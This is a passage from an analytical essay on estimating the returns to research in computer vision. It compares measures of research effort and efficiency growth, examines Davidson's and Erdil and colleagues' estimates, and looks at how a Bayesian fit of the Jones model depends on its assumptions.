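Sources also disagree about how fast vision grew compared with the rest of AI. ETO names vision as one of the two fields that drove the growth in AI research after 2017. But Stanford HAI reports that publications on pattern recognition and on machine learning more than doubled after 2015, while vision grew less. The two sources cover different periods and define vision differently. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, treats pattern recognition as part of computer vision, whereas Stanford HAI lists it separately. Because pattern recognition grew quickly, the choice of category changes the measured growth of vision even when the underlying research is the same.

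A broad label can also include a lot of research that has little to do with making vision models more efficient. CSET groups scientific papers that cite one another into clusters, and it labels a cluster as computer vision if at least a quarter of its papers concern vision and no other branch of AI is more common. In February 2021, 1,105 clusters met this standard. Vision papers made up between a quarter and a half of the papers in 43% of these clusters, and more than three-quarters in only 24%. One of the labelled clusters contains 518 papers about how primates recognise faces.

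There are good arguments for both definitions. The narrow count is favoured by the fact that the efficiency series begins with AlexNet and consists almost entirely of deep neural networks, so research on older techniques contributed little to the measured gains. But the narrow count treats everyone who enters it as new effort, even though many were already vision researchers who had changed methods and brought with them image collections, ways of testing models and years of experience.

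The narrow count also includes research that doesn't improve efficiency. A team that trains an existing network to find tumours in medical scans may publish a paper with both tags, although the network is no more efficient than before. If such applications became a larger share of the field as deep learning matured, the number of people working on better methods grew more slowly than the number of authors. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which input measure they use and that they have too little data to choose one in a more principled way.

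### Borrowed ideas, experience and unpublished work

Neither vision count includes work from outside the field, such as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers developed for machine translation and others later adapted to images. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) point out that deep learning uses similar techniques and designs across many fields.

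The effect of such borrowing on r depends on how fast the outside research grew. If it grew at the same rate as vision research, leaving it out would make no difference, since only growth rates enter the calculation. If it grew more slowly, the vision count overstates the growth of total effort and the resulting r is too low. Suppose that vision authors and AI researchers in general contributed equally to the gains, and that their numbers grew by 0.64 and 0.08 per year. Effort would then have grown by 0.36 per year, doubling every 23 months instead of every 13. The equal weights are only an illustration, because there is no reliable way to measure how much of the progress came from outside vision research.

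Counts of people also don't adjust for differences in skill and experience. When a field grows almost 600-fold in ten years, most of the people in it are new. Effort grew more slowly than the number of authors if newcomers were less productive on average than existing researchers, and faster if the field attracted more talented people as it became prominent.

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure these differences by training a neural network on the publication histories and institutions of the teams that wrote 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network compressed this information into one number for each team, which they call its human capital, and used that number to predict the paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. On papers it had not seen, the network's predictions explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, about four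 to five times as much as common measures such as earlier citations. Unlike most of those measures, the network also worked for researchers with at most two earlier publications.

But this number doesn't measure how fast total effort grew. As Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, human capital has no natural unit, so a team with twice another's score isn't necessarily equivalent to twice as many researchers. The scores are useful for comparing teams, but calculating a growth rate for the whole field would require scores that can be added up. Citations and journal rankings are also imperfect evidence of scientific merit.

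All these counts omit companies' unpublished work. This could matter because companies came to dominate the development of leading models. According to Stanford HAI (2023), universities released most significant machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2022 companies produced 32 and universities three. If companies published a smaller share of their research than universities did, the counts would miss a growing part of total effort, and so understate its growth and overstate r.

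This bias was probably modest for vision in the decade to 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that even companies known for secrecy were fairly open about their AI research, and that researchers widely shared papers, code and software tools. The counts are less reliable for recent work on language models, where companies share much less.

### Spending and wages

Research spending covers both labour and computing equipment, but the same amount of money doesn't always buy the same amount of research. If a laboratory's budget and its employees' salaries both double, it can employ only as many people as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore convert spending into an effective number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues explain that, for the United States economy, Bloom's group divides total investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher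 education. The result is the number of such men the money could have hired.

Effort is research spending divided by wages, so its growth rate is the growth rate of spending minus that of wages. If spending grows by 0.30 per year and wages by 0.05, effort grows by 0.25. Omitting this correction would overstate growth in effort and understate r.

The accuracy of dividing spending by wages to measure research effort depends on the wage series. Erdil and colleagues note that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. They also cite evidence that dividing by average wages may not be enough, because the researchers added by a larger budget can be less productive than existing ones. A general graduate wage series could be especially misleading for AI. If AI researchers' pay rose faster than that of other graduates, dividing by the general series would overstate the growth in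 effort.

Computing equipment creates the opposite problem, because its price has fallen while wages have risen. Suppose a laboratory spends the same amount on computing every year, but each year a dollar buys 30% more of it. Its experiments can grow by 30% a year, yet dividing its computing budget by rising wages would suggest that this part of its effort is shrinking. For research that depends heavily on computing power, it is better to divide labour spending by wages and equipment spending by the price of computation.

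Neither the author count nor the paper count uses spending data. A spending series for vision would be difficult to construct because companies don't usually report their vision spending separately from their other AI research, and much of the equipment serves several fields. Researchers sometimes have a more direct measure of effort. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used the number of test runs that its developers completed each day on a shared public system, but vision research has no central log of its experiments.

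### Combining labour and compute

When researchers and computing power both contribute to progress, a combined input has to give each an appropriate weight. The usual choice is the compute share, the percentage by which research output rises when experimental compute rises by 1%. If the weights of labour and compute add up to 1, the growth rate of the combined input is

g_I = compute share × growth of compute + (1 − compute share) × growth of labour

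Ho and Whitfill apply this formula to language models, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put the company's compute growth at 1.3 per year and its staff growth at 0.85, so compute doubled about every six months and staff about every ten. With a compute share of 0.67, the combined input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 per year. They take training efficiency for language models to grow at 1.1 per year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

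Counting only labour or only compute would change the result considerably. Staff growth alone would give an r of 1.29, and compute growth alone would give 0.85. The combined estimate must lie between the two, and the compute share determines whether it is above or below 1.

Ho and Whitfill infer the compute share from OpenAI's spending. A company that uses its research budget well will move money between researchers and compute until an extra dollar produces the same benefit in either use. In a competitive market, compute's share of the budget then equals its weight in the formula. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which implies a compute share of 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff, include stock compensation, and use a broader definition of research spending. The value of 0.67 is the average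 of these two estimates. Across that range, r varies only from 0.99 to 0.93, so the exact share has little effect here.

Two other problems could matter more, and they bias r in opposite directions. First, the estimate omits research at universities and other companies, which also benefits OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute probably both grew more slowly at universities, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise r. Second, their compute figure comes from OpenAI's annual spending on compute, but computation grew faster than spending because prices fell. If each dollar bought 30% more computation every year, the combined input would have grown by 1.33 per year, and r would be about 0.83.

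For vision, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the compute share from research results instead of budgets. They compiled data on 151 models from 2012 to 2021 that either classified images in the ImageNet dataset or located objects in images from the Microsoft COCO dataset. For each model, they recorded the compute used, the team's human capital and the improvement over the models the field usually compared it with. They compared papers from the same period to see how improvements varied with compute and human capital.

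With the two tasks pooled, a 1% increase in compute was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% more progress, and a 1% increase in human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% more. Compute therefore accounted for about 34% to 37% of the combined effect. Across all versions of the analysis, its share ranged from 29% to 44%. Equipment makes up less than 20% of research spending in most American science and engineering, so vision research depends unusually heavily on computing, though apparently less than OpenAI's work does.

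This comparison requires some caution because Besiroglu and colleagues compared individual papers, and a large computing budget might help one team outperform another without having the same effect on the whole field. They also assumed that researchers can partly replace computing power with labour, and the reverse. Their data supported this assumption but covered only laboratories that had a reasonable amount of both.

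A combined input for vision also needs a growth rate for compute, but the available figures cover AI more generally. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) finds that the training compute of milestone AI systems doubled about every six months after deep learning took off around 2010, a growth rate of 1.39 per year. Compute for the largest systems, mostly from big companies, doubled about every ten months.

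As a rough illustration, suppose that compute had a share of 0.36 in vision research and grew by 1.39 per year. With authors growing by 0.64 per year, the combined input would have grown by 0.91 per year, doubling about every nine months. Efficiency grew at almost exactly the same rate according to Erdil and Besiroglu, so r would be close to 1 instead of 1.45. If compute had doubled every ten months instead, the combined input would have grown by 0.71 per year.

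These figures could overstate or understate the growth of compute in the field. Epoch's data cover the final training runs of prominent systems, not the many smaller experiments behind them. A typical vision paper used far less compute than a milestone system, and its compute may have grown more slowly. But the number of projects also increased, so the field's total compute could have grown faster than compute per model.

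## Dividing the growth rates, and how each choice moves the answer

The best-known ratio estimate for vision is an r of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues got it by combining a nine-month doubling time for efficiency with their count of authors who publish on both vision and deep learning. Between 2012 and 2022, efficiency doubled 13.3 times, while the implied number of authors doubled 9.2 times, or once every 13 months. The equivalent continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.64 per year, and r is the first divided by the second.

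Erdil and colleagues calculate the same ratio for three other areas of software with similarly sparse data, and all three values are higher than for vision: 1.51 for linear programming, 1.66 for reinforcement learning and 4.17 for SAT solvers. Efficiency in linear programming doubled only every 6.3 years, more than eight times as slowly as in vision, but the number of authors also grew slowly, so r is almost the same in both fields.

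### Davidson's earlier estimate

Tom Davidson, who later wrote about software feedback loops with Eth, had already divided two growth rates for vision in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how quickly AI might come to automate all cognitive work. He needed a value of r for AI software in general, and vision had the best data he knew of.

He used OpenAI's 16-month halving time for efficiency, which is a growth rate of 52% per year. He describes this as a fall in the computation needed to run a model, but the 16-month figure is for training. The corresponding figure for running a model is 15 months, which would have raised his growth rate to 55%.

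Davidson took his effort series from a 2020 dissertation by Besiroglu, who estimated spending by multiplying the number of vision-paper authors in each country by the average salary of scientists there. After adjusting for inflation, Davidson put the growth of this spending at 20% per year from 2012 to 2020. Dividing 52% by 20% gives 2.6, which he rounds to 2.5.

He had little confidence in the 20%, which seemed high to him for real research inputs. He noted that the number of distinct authors need not track the number of full-time researchers. The salary weights are also the same for everyone in a country, though he expected most new researchers to be young. If effort grew more slowly than 20%, the ratio should be higher than 2.5.

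But Davidson halved the estimate to 1.25, following *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of advanced AI, which assumes that progress towards such systems is about half as fast as progress on ImageNet. Cotra argues that researchers on ImageNet can quickly see whether an idea works, whereas nobody can test ideas that way on a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. Davidson adds that the areas of AI where people measure efficiency are probably the ones that improve fastest. He also mentions that some new methods save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, which is a reason against the adjustment.

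The evidence for the halving is weak. Efficiency in image recognition has not improved especially fast compared with the other tasks that researchers have measured. Eth and Davidson list OpenAI estimates of efficiency doubling times of four and six months for language translation and four months for the game of Go, though these analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods. The case for a discount therefore depends on tasks for which nobody has data. The discount also adjusts only efficiency growth, though growth in research effort may differ between fields too. In the same dissertation data, effort grew by 36% per year in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked data points). Dividing Davidson's halved efficiency growth of 26% by the average effort growth across the three fields, about 33%, gives 0.8. That combination may be too pessimistic, because efficiency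 may also have improved faster in the fields where effort grew faster.

Davidson treated 1.25 as a central value in a range from 0.8 to 5 when he ran his model many times with different inputs. He reports that using 2.5 instead would make AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks arrive about three years earlier.

Davidson's 1.25 is close to the 1.45 of Erdil and colleagues only by coincidence. His effort series grows about a third as fast as theirs, which raises r by a factor of 3.2. His efficiency series also grows more slowly, which lowers r by a factor of 1.8, and the halving lowers it again. If he had used the nine-month doubling time with his own spending series, he would have got 4.6 before any discount. If Erdil and colleagues had used a 16-month doubling time with their author count, they would have got 0.82.

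### Changing the efficiency series

The table keeps the effort series fixed, with the number of authors doubling every 13 months, and varies the efficiency doubling time. The efficiency doubling times are published estimates, except for 13 months, which is the break-even value.

| Efficiency doubling time | Origin | r |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Lower end of the 95% interval around the nine-month estimate | 3.3 |
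| 9 months | Statistical fit to published models | 1.45 |
| 10.8 months | Thompson and colleagues, one pass through the network | 1.2 |
| 13 months | Break-even | 1 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown, retrained models | 0.82 |
| 25 months | Upper end of the 95% interval | 0.52 |

The exponent is 1 when efficiency and effort double at the same rate. With this author count, that happens when efficiency doubles every 13 months, which lies between the two headline estimates. The choice of estimate alone therefore determines whether returns are increasing, as with the statistical fit, or diminishing, as with the retraining experiments.

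Each estimate's uncertainty range also reaches the threshold. The 95% interval for the statistical fit easily includes 13 months. Reasonable changes to the training settings in Hernandez and Brown's experiments could put their doubling time between 13 and 19 months, so r would lie between 0.69 and 1.

The value of r also depends on which summary figure is used from a single paper. Erdil and Besiroglu's best-fitting coefficients imply a halving time of 8.1 months instead of nine, and an r of 1.6. Their separate halving times for different levels of accuracy would give an r of 1.7 at a top-1 accuracy of 60%, 2.4 at 84% and almost 19 at 88%. The last value mostly reflects the ceiling on accuracy in their equation, so few people would take it as a measure of returns to research, but it comes from the same data and the same count of authors as the others.

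The wide spread may partly reflect a real difference between small and large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites work arguing that the training efficiency of language models improved by a factor of 1.5 per year at small scale and 2.5 per year at the scale of the leading models. These rates imply doubling times of about 21 and nine months, an even wider gap than the one between the two vision estimates. If vision behaves similarly, the same researchers produced increasing returns for large models and diminishing returns for small ones, and a single r for the whole field would hide this. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider neither retraining models to a fixed accuracy nor fitting an averaged rate completely satisfactory, though they think either is better than no estimate.

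### Changing the effort series

The next table gives results for different measures of effort, using both headline efficiency estimates. "Sourced" means the growth rate comes from published data or follows directly from a published result. "Illustrative" means the calculation also needs an assumption about vision research that nobody has checked.

| Measure of effort | Doubling time | r at nine months | r at 16 months | Basis |
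|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and compute combined | 9 months | 1.0 | 0.57 | Illustrative |
| Authors, vision and deep learning | 13 months | 1.45 | 0.82 | Sourced |
| Papers, vision and deep learning | 14 months | 1.5 | 0.87 | Illustrative |
| Authors, all vision | 40 months | 4.5 | 2.5 | Illustrative |
| Spending, vision authors weighted by salary | 42 months | 4.6 | 2.6 | Sourced |
| Articles, all vision | 50 months | 5.6 | 3.1 | Sourced |
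| Publications, all AI | 100 months | 11 | 6.2 | Sourced |

The illustrative rows for papers and for all vision authors use the earlier example, where average authors per paper rose from 3 to 4.5 over ten years. Under that assumption, counting people instead of papers makes little difference, and the boundaries of the field matter far more. Dropping the requirement that a paper also concern deep learning multiplies r by three or four, which puts it well above 1 with either efficiency series.

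Davidson's spending series belongs with the broad counts, although it also starts from numbers of authors. It grows by 20% per year, almost the same as the illustrative rate for all vision authors. Strictly, a spending series should also allow for rising pay, and Davidson assumes elsewhere in his report that researchers' salaries rise by 2% per year after inflation. The number of researchers would then have grown by about 18% per year, and his unrounded ratio would be 2.9 instead of 2.6.

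The narrow author count is the closer match for an efficiency series made up of deep networks, but it may have missed many authors in 2012. With the 16-month efficiency series, r would be 1 if authors had grown about 180-fold over the decade instead of almost 600-fold. An undercount in 2012 could explain that difference only if the classifier missed more than two-thirds of the relevant authors that year and none in 2022. That seems unlikely, though a smaller undercount would still bring r closer to 1.

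#### Including compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures effort as the spending-weighted average of the growth rates of three inputs: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with research. The third was presumably negligible in vision before 2022, so the calculation needs only researchers and experimental compute.

The table's combined input assumes a compute share of 36% and compute that doubled every six months, the rate for prominent AI systems in general. Because compute grew faster than the number of authors, including compute always lowers r. At that rate of compute growth, the nine-month estimate of r falls below 1 when the compute share exceeds 38%. Besiroglu and colleagues found shares from 29% to 44% in different versions of their analysis of vision models. As the share rises across that range, r falls from 1.08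 to 0.96.

The growth of compute is the weaker assumption. If compute in vision research doubled every ten months, as it did for the largest AI systems, r would be 1.3, and it would stay well above 1 even with a compute share of 44%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies publish their annual spending on experimental compute in each area. No comparable data exist for vision, but they would improve the estimate of r more than a better count of authors would.

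#### Ideas from outside the field

Accounting for ideas from other fields can raise or lower r, depending on which return one wants to estimate. In the earlier example, where vision researchers and AI researchers in general contributed equally to the gains, combined effort doubled every 23 months. With the series in which efficiency doubles every nine months, that gives an r of 2.6. But this is the return to doubling both groups at once. Since vision researchers have half the weight, doubling their number alone would produce half as many doublings of efficiency, or 1.3.

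That is lower than 1.45, because the simple ratio includes all progress in the field as if vision researchers had produced it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a simple model of one field overstates the case for self-accelerating progress if software progress elsewhere produced some of the measured gains.

### Matching the years

A ratio estimate is only meaningful if both growth rates cover the same period. For computer hardware, Davidson calculated r by dividing the growth in computing power per dollar by the growth in cumulative research spending on semiconductors. From 1970 to 2008, these rates were 61% and 8.5% per year, and he got an r of 7.1. From 2008 to 2018, they were 23% and 5.4%, and r was 4.3. Dividing the earlier growth in computing power by the later growth in spending would give 11, and dividing the later growth in computing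 power by the earlier growth in spending would give 2.7.

Vision has a milder version of the problem, since Hernandez and Brown's series ends three years before the author count, which probably grew fastest at the start. If the number of authors grew by 0.75 per year until 2019 and by 0.37 afterwards, the total for the decade would be unchanged, but the rate that matches the efficiency series would be 0.75, and r would be 0.69. In the extreme case where all the growth happened before 2019, the matching rate would be 0.91, and r would be 0.57. The mismatch in years cannot make r lower than this unless the number of authors shrank after 2019.

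The nine-month estimate avoids this mismatch because its efficiency data and author count both cover 2012 to 2022. But most of its models date from the later years. If the fit mainly reflects progress in those years and the number of authors grew more slowly then, the relevant r would be higher than 1.45.

The broad count of vision articles, by contrast, only starts in 2017 and probably overstates growth over the whole decade, so r should be even higher than the already high 5.6.

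### Percentages and continuous rates

The formula requires continuous growth rates, but people often describe growth by the percentage increase over a year. The difference is negligible when growth is slow. It changes r by less than 0.01 for the American economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% and research by 5.15%. The difference matters for computer vision because growth there was so fast.

A nine-month doubling time means that efficiency rises by 152% in a year, and a 13-month doubling time means that the number of authors rises by 89%. Mistakenly dividing these percentages gives 1.7 instead of 1.45. With the 16-month series, efficiency rises by 68% in a year, and the same mistake gives 0.77 instead of 0.82.

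Using yearly percentages instead of continuous rates moves r further from 1, because compounding increases the larger growth rate by a greater proportion than the smaller one. It can't move r across the threshold of 1, because equal continuous rates always correspond to equal percentages.

Mixing the two kinds of rate is a worse mistake:

| Efficiency growth | Author growth | r at nine months | r at 16 months |
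|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| Yearly percentage | Yearly percentage | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| Yearly percentage | Continuous | 2.4 | 1.07 |
| Continuous | Yearly percentage | 1.04 | 0.58 |

In the third row, the 16-month estimate ends up on the wrong side of 1. This mistake is easy to make because papers report both kinds of rate, often without labeling which is which. For example, Davidson's 52% is a continuous rate, while Erdil and Besiroglu convert the same 16-month doubling time into a yearly percentage, 68.2%. If the 20% in Davidson's division is also a yearly percentage, the matching continuous rate is 18%, and his unrounded ratio should be about 2.9.

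Doubling times avoid the problem, as long as both are in the same unit. Orders of magnitude per year also avoid it, because converting them to continuous rates multiplies both by the same constant, which cancels in the division.

### Yearly and cumulative effort

The author count measures yearly effort, but Davidson defines r by cumulative effort, as he does in his later work with Eth. The two can grow at different rates when growth has not been steady, as in semiconductor research. Annual spending there grew by about 4% per year from 2000 to 2020 but faster in earlier decades, so cumulative spending grew by 5.4% per year from 2006 to 2022. Computing power per dollar for graphics chips rose by 28% per year over the same years. Dividing that 28% by the growth rate of cumulative spending gives Davidson's estimate of 5.2, while dividing it by the growth rate of annual spending would give 7.

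For vision, the result depends on how much relevant research existed before 2012. This starting stock can be measured in years of work at the 2012 level. If the number of authors had always doubled every 13 months, the stock in 2012 would have been about 1.6 years of work, and cumulative effort would have grown at the same rate as annual effort. The smaller the starting stock, the faster cumulative effort grows in percentage terms, because each new year of research adds more relative to the existing total.

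The table varies the starting stock while holding growth in the number of authors at 0.64 per year and the efficiency doubling time at nine months. The starting stocks are illustrative.

| Stock in 2012, in years of work at the 2012 level | Growth of cumulative effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 1.6 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

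Researchers had studied neural networks for decades before AlexNet, and AlexNet drew on that work. This suggests a larger stock and a higher r than would be appropriate if useful research on deep networks for vision had barely begun by then, though nobody knows how much of the earlier research to include.

The correction can also raise the estimated return above the threshold when efficiency is assumed to grow at the slower rate, doubling every 16 months. With a stock of five years, cumulative effort grew by 0.48 per year from 2012 to 2019. Dividing the slower efficiency growth rate by this gives a return of 1.09 instead of 0.82.

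Neither measure is always right. In the Jones model, progress between two dates depends on the sum of each year's effort raised to the power lambda. If lambda is 1, the sum is cumulative effort. If lambda is below 1, the early years count for more. If lambda is very large, the years with the most effort dominate the sum, and Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio of annual growth rates is then correct as long as effort rose continuously, even if not at a steady rate.

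For example, if the ten-year stock came from constant effort over the decade before 2012, and all of AlexNet's efficiency resulted from it, the true r is 2.2 when lambda is 0.5, 2.0 when lambda is 1, and 1.8 when lambda is 2. It approaches 1.45 only as lambda becomes very large. Economists usually expect lambda to be at most 1, which is a reason to use cumulative effort where the history is known. The history is not known for vision, and Erdil and colleagues caution that few fields have followed the same version of the model since they began.

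Davidson recognised that the distinction affected his own estimate, because his model requires cumulative effort but the 20% refers to annual spending. He noted that if spending had grown more slowly before 2012, cumulative effort grew by less than 20% per year. In that case, his estimate of 2.5 was too low even before he halved it.

### Time lags

Research takes time to produce more efficient models. If the delay is two years, the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2022 reflect research from 2010 to 2020, so the effort series should cover those earlier years. If effort grew at a constant rate throughout, this shift doesn't change the estimate.

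The lag matters if growth changed around 2012. Suppose the number of relevant authors grew by 0.30 per year before then and by 0.64 afterwards. With a two-year lag, the average growth rate of the effort behind the decade's progress is 0.57, and r rises from 1.45 to 1.6. The effect is larger for the shorter efficiency series, where r rises from 0.82 to 0.96, because the two slow years make up more of the period.

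The delay between finishing a project and publishing it largely cancels, even when growth is uneven, because it shifts both series by a similar amount. Authors enter the count when they publish, and the efficiency data mostly date models by publication. A lag distorts r only if it separates the research from the models that benefit from it, for instance because developers take a few years to adopt a new technique.

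When the growth rate of effort changes, the growth rate of efficiency takes time to adjust fully. Davidson estimates that if annual spending on hardware research suddenly began to grow by 17% per year instead of about 5%, more than ten years would pass before computing power per dollar improved at its new rate. The adjustment is faster in vision because new effort quickly outweighs the old. With authors doubling every 13 months and lambda at 1, half of any remaining gap between efficiency's current growth rate and its eventual one closes every 13 months. Most of the gap would close within four years, but that is over half the length of Hernandez and Brown's series. The delay arises because effort accumulates, so an estimate that uses cumulative effort already includes it, and correcting for it again would count it twice.

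### Which choices matter most

The table ranks the choices by the factor by which they change r, using the examples above.

| Choice | Change in r | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| All vision articles instead of deep-learning authors | 1.45 to 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Halving efficiency growth to represent advanced AI | 2.5 to 1.25 | 2 |
| 16-month instead of nine-month efficiency doubling | 1.45 to 0.82 | 1.8 |
| Yearly percentage for efficiency, continuous rate for authors | 1.45 to 2.4 | 1.7 |
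| Adding compute that doubles every six months | 1.45 to 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Cumulative effort with a starting stock of ten years | 1.45 to 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Matching the author count to the years up to 2019 | 0.82 to 0.69 | 1.2 |
| Yearly percentages for both rates | 1.45 to 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Two-year lag after slower growth before 2012 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Papers instead of authors | 1.45 to 1.5 | 1.1 |

The order depends on the assumptions behind the illustrative examples, but the top of the list is unlikely to change. The choice of field boundaries matters most, and counting all AI publications instead of vision articles would double its effect again. Statistical uncertainty is just as important, but it has no row because it is not a choice. Across the 95% interval for the nine-month estimate alone, r varies by a factor of about six.

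The two unit errors have definite corrections, but more careful arithmetic cannot settle the other choices, which involve disagreements about what counts as vision research, what counts as progress, and how much work preceded AlexNet.

Even the smaller effects matter, because both headline results are close to the threshold of 1. The higher result is 1.45, and the lower one, 0.82, would reach 1 if multiplied by only 1.2. With the slower efficiency series, a starting stock of five years is enough to produce increasing returns. With the faster series, adding compute removes nearly all of the margin above 1, and raising the compute share from 36% to 38% or 39% would remove the rest.

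## Estimating the exponent with a statistical model

Dividing two growth rates gives a single estimate of r with no measure of its uncertainty. Erdil and colleagues therefore also estimated r for computer vision with a statistical model, which gives a range of values and their probabilities. Their median is 1.44, close to the ratio estimate of 1.45, and their 90% interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42.

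With plenty of data, researchers can fit the Jones model by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The model has three unknown parameters (lambda, beta and theta), and allowing for randomness adds at least one more, so this method needs at least four observations of efficiency. For vision, Erdil and colleagues had only the average growth rate from 2012 to 2022, which amounts to one observation of the total gain. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which can work with so little data because it starts from explicit assumptions about which parameter values are plausible.

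### Adding noise to the Jones model

In the Jones model, research effort completely determines progress. Real research is less predictable, since some projects fail and others produce a method that benefits the whole field. Erdil and colleagues represent this with a random term. If q stands for A^(−beta) × I^lambda, which sets the pace of research, their equation is

dA/A = theta × q × dt + sigma × √q × dW

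The first term is the original Jones model, applied to a short period dt. In the second term, dW is a random shock that averages zero, and sigma sets the typical size of the shocks.

The size of the shocks also grows with q, but only as its square root, because independent shocks partly cancel out. If research proceeds four times as fast, expected progress is four times as large, but the random fluctuations are only twice as large.

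For this kind of noise, a known formula gives the probability of any final level of efficiency, given the starting level, the effort and the parameters, so the noise model is convenient when data are scarce. But it allows only gradual fluctuations, and real progress sometimes jumps. Erdil and colleagues warn that ignoring jumps can bias the estimates. In Hernandez and Brown's experiments, efficiency nearly doubled in under three months of 2017, but a single observation for the whole decade contains no information about such jumps.

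### From broad priors to a narrow interval

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone considers plausible before seeing the data. For both lambda and beta, Erdil and colleagues chose a half-Cauchy distribution, which covers all positive numbers and has a long upper tail. Its median is 1, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.08 and 12.7.

Since r is lambda divided by beta, these two priors also determine a prior for r. Its median is 1, so increasing and diminishing returns are equally likely before the update. Its 90% interval runs from 0.027 to 37.5, a range of about 1,400-fold.

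Theta and sigma are harder because their values depend on the units. Erdil and colleagues measure efficiency and effort relative to their levels at the start of the period, which leaves only the unit of time. They choose this unit so that steady exponential growth is a typical outcome, as it is in many technologies. For each pair of lambda and beta, their baseline is the growth rate of efficiency that the ratio formula implies, r × g_I. Another half-Cauchy variable determines the starting speed, which is the initial growth rate of efficiency as a multiple of that baseline. The median starting speed is 1 if beta is at least 1, and somewhat higher otherwise because of a constraint that keeps efficiency positive.

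The update gives more weight to combinations of parameters that make the observed gain likely. A doubling every nine months for ten years is about a 10,300-fold gain, and the number of authors grew almost 600-fold over the same period. With a starting speed of 1 and no noise, an r of 0.2 would have produced less than a fourfold gain and an r of 5 a gain of tens of trillions, so the update makes such values very unlikely.

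Afterwards, half of the probability for r lies between 1.24 and 1.60. The 5th percentile is 0.82, so the probability that r is below 1 is between 5% and 25%. The 90% interval spans a factor of three, down from 1,400.

### How much of the narrowing comes from data

One observation can rule out extreme values, but the close match between the median and the ratio estimate owes a lot to the prior. Without noise, and with effort growing at a constant rate, the model has a simple solution:

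G^beta = 1 + s × (F^lambda − 1)

G is the factor by which efficiency rose, F is the factor by which effort rose, and s is the starting speed. If s is 1, the equation reduces to G^beta = F^lambda, and r is exactly the ratio estimate. The prior for s is centred near 1, so the median of r is unsurprisingly close to 1.45. Using this prior means assuming that the ratio formula is typically about right, but it doesn't build in the value 1.45, because r can still take any value when the baseline is set.

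The vision data do not determine how fast efficiency initially grew. The table uses the simple solution to show how r changes if this growth was three times as fast as the baseline, or a third as fast.

| Beta | r with a fast start | r with a slow start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

A fast start lowers r because much of the decade's progress then came from an early period when improvements were easy to find. The effect is large if beta is small, since the early advantage then fades more slowly. The published interval for r therefore mainly reflects assumptions about the starting speed, beta and the noise, none of which can be determined from the single observation.

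Erdil and colleagues applied the same method to three other areas of software, again using one observation for each. The numbers of doublings in the table follow from their efficiency data and ratio estimates.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency | Doublings of effort | Ratio estimate | Bayesian median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 13.3 | 9.2 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
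| Reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 10.5 | 2.5 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Vision has by far the narrowest interval relative to its median, although it has no more observations than the other fields. This is because its measured effort doubled so many times that the starting speed matters less. But that growth comes from the narrow count of deep-learning authors, which was small and uncertain in 2012. If effort had grown as fast as the broad count of vision articles, it would have doubled only 2.4 times in ten years. The median of r would then be much higher, and the interval would probably be about as wide relative to its median as those for the other fields.

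For linear programming, the median is well below the ratio estimate. Erdil and colleagues explain that when the method has only one observation and progress is much slower than the baseline, it tends to attribute the slowness partly to diminishing returns. They say the choice of time unit affects the results quite significantly, even though they intended their priors to be uninformative.

#### The missing uncertainty about efficiency

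The interval for r also appears to leave out the uncertainty about efficiency itself. Erdil and colleagues list the doubling time simply as nine months, and their description of the update includes no allowance for error in that figure. The paper that produced it gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months.

If the two sources of uncertainty are independent and each is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, combining them would widen the 90% interval for r from 0.82–2.42 to about 0.5–3.9. The probability that r is below 1 would rise from about 13% to about 27%. This rough calculation suggests that the published interval is much too narrow, even if the author count is exactly right.

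The median also depends on the choice of efficiency estimate, and using a statistical model does not make the result less sensitive to that choice. Because the median stays so close to the ratio estimate for vision, replacing nine months with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months would probably give a median of about 0.8.

### Why lambda and beta remain unknown

The model also gives separate estimates of lambda and beta. For vision, lambda has a median of 1.41 and a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02, and beta has a median of 0.99 and an interval from 0.22 to 4.05.

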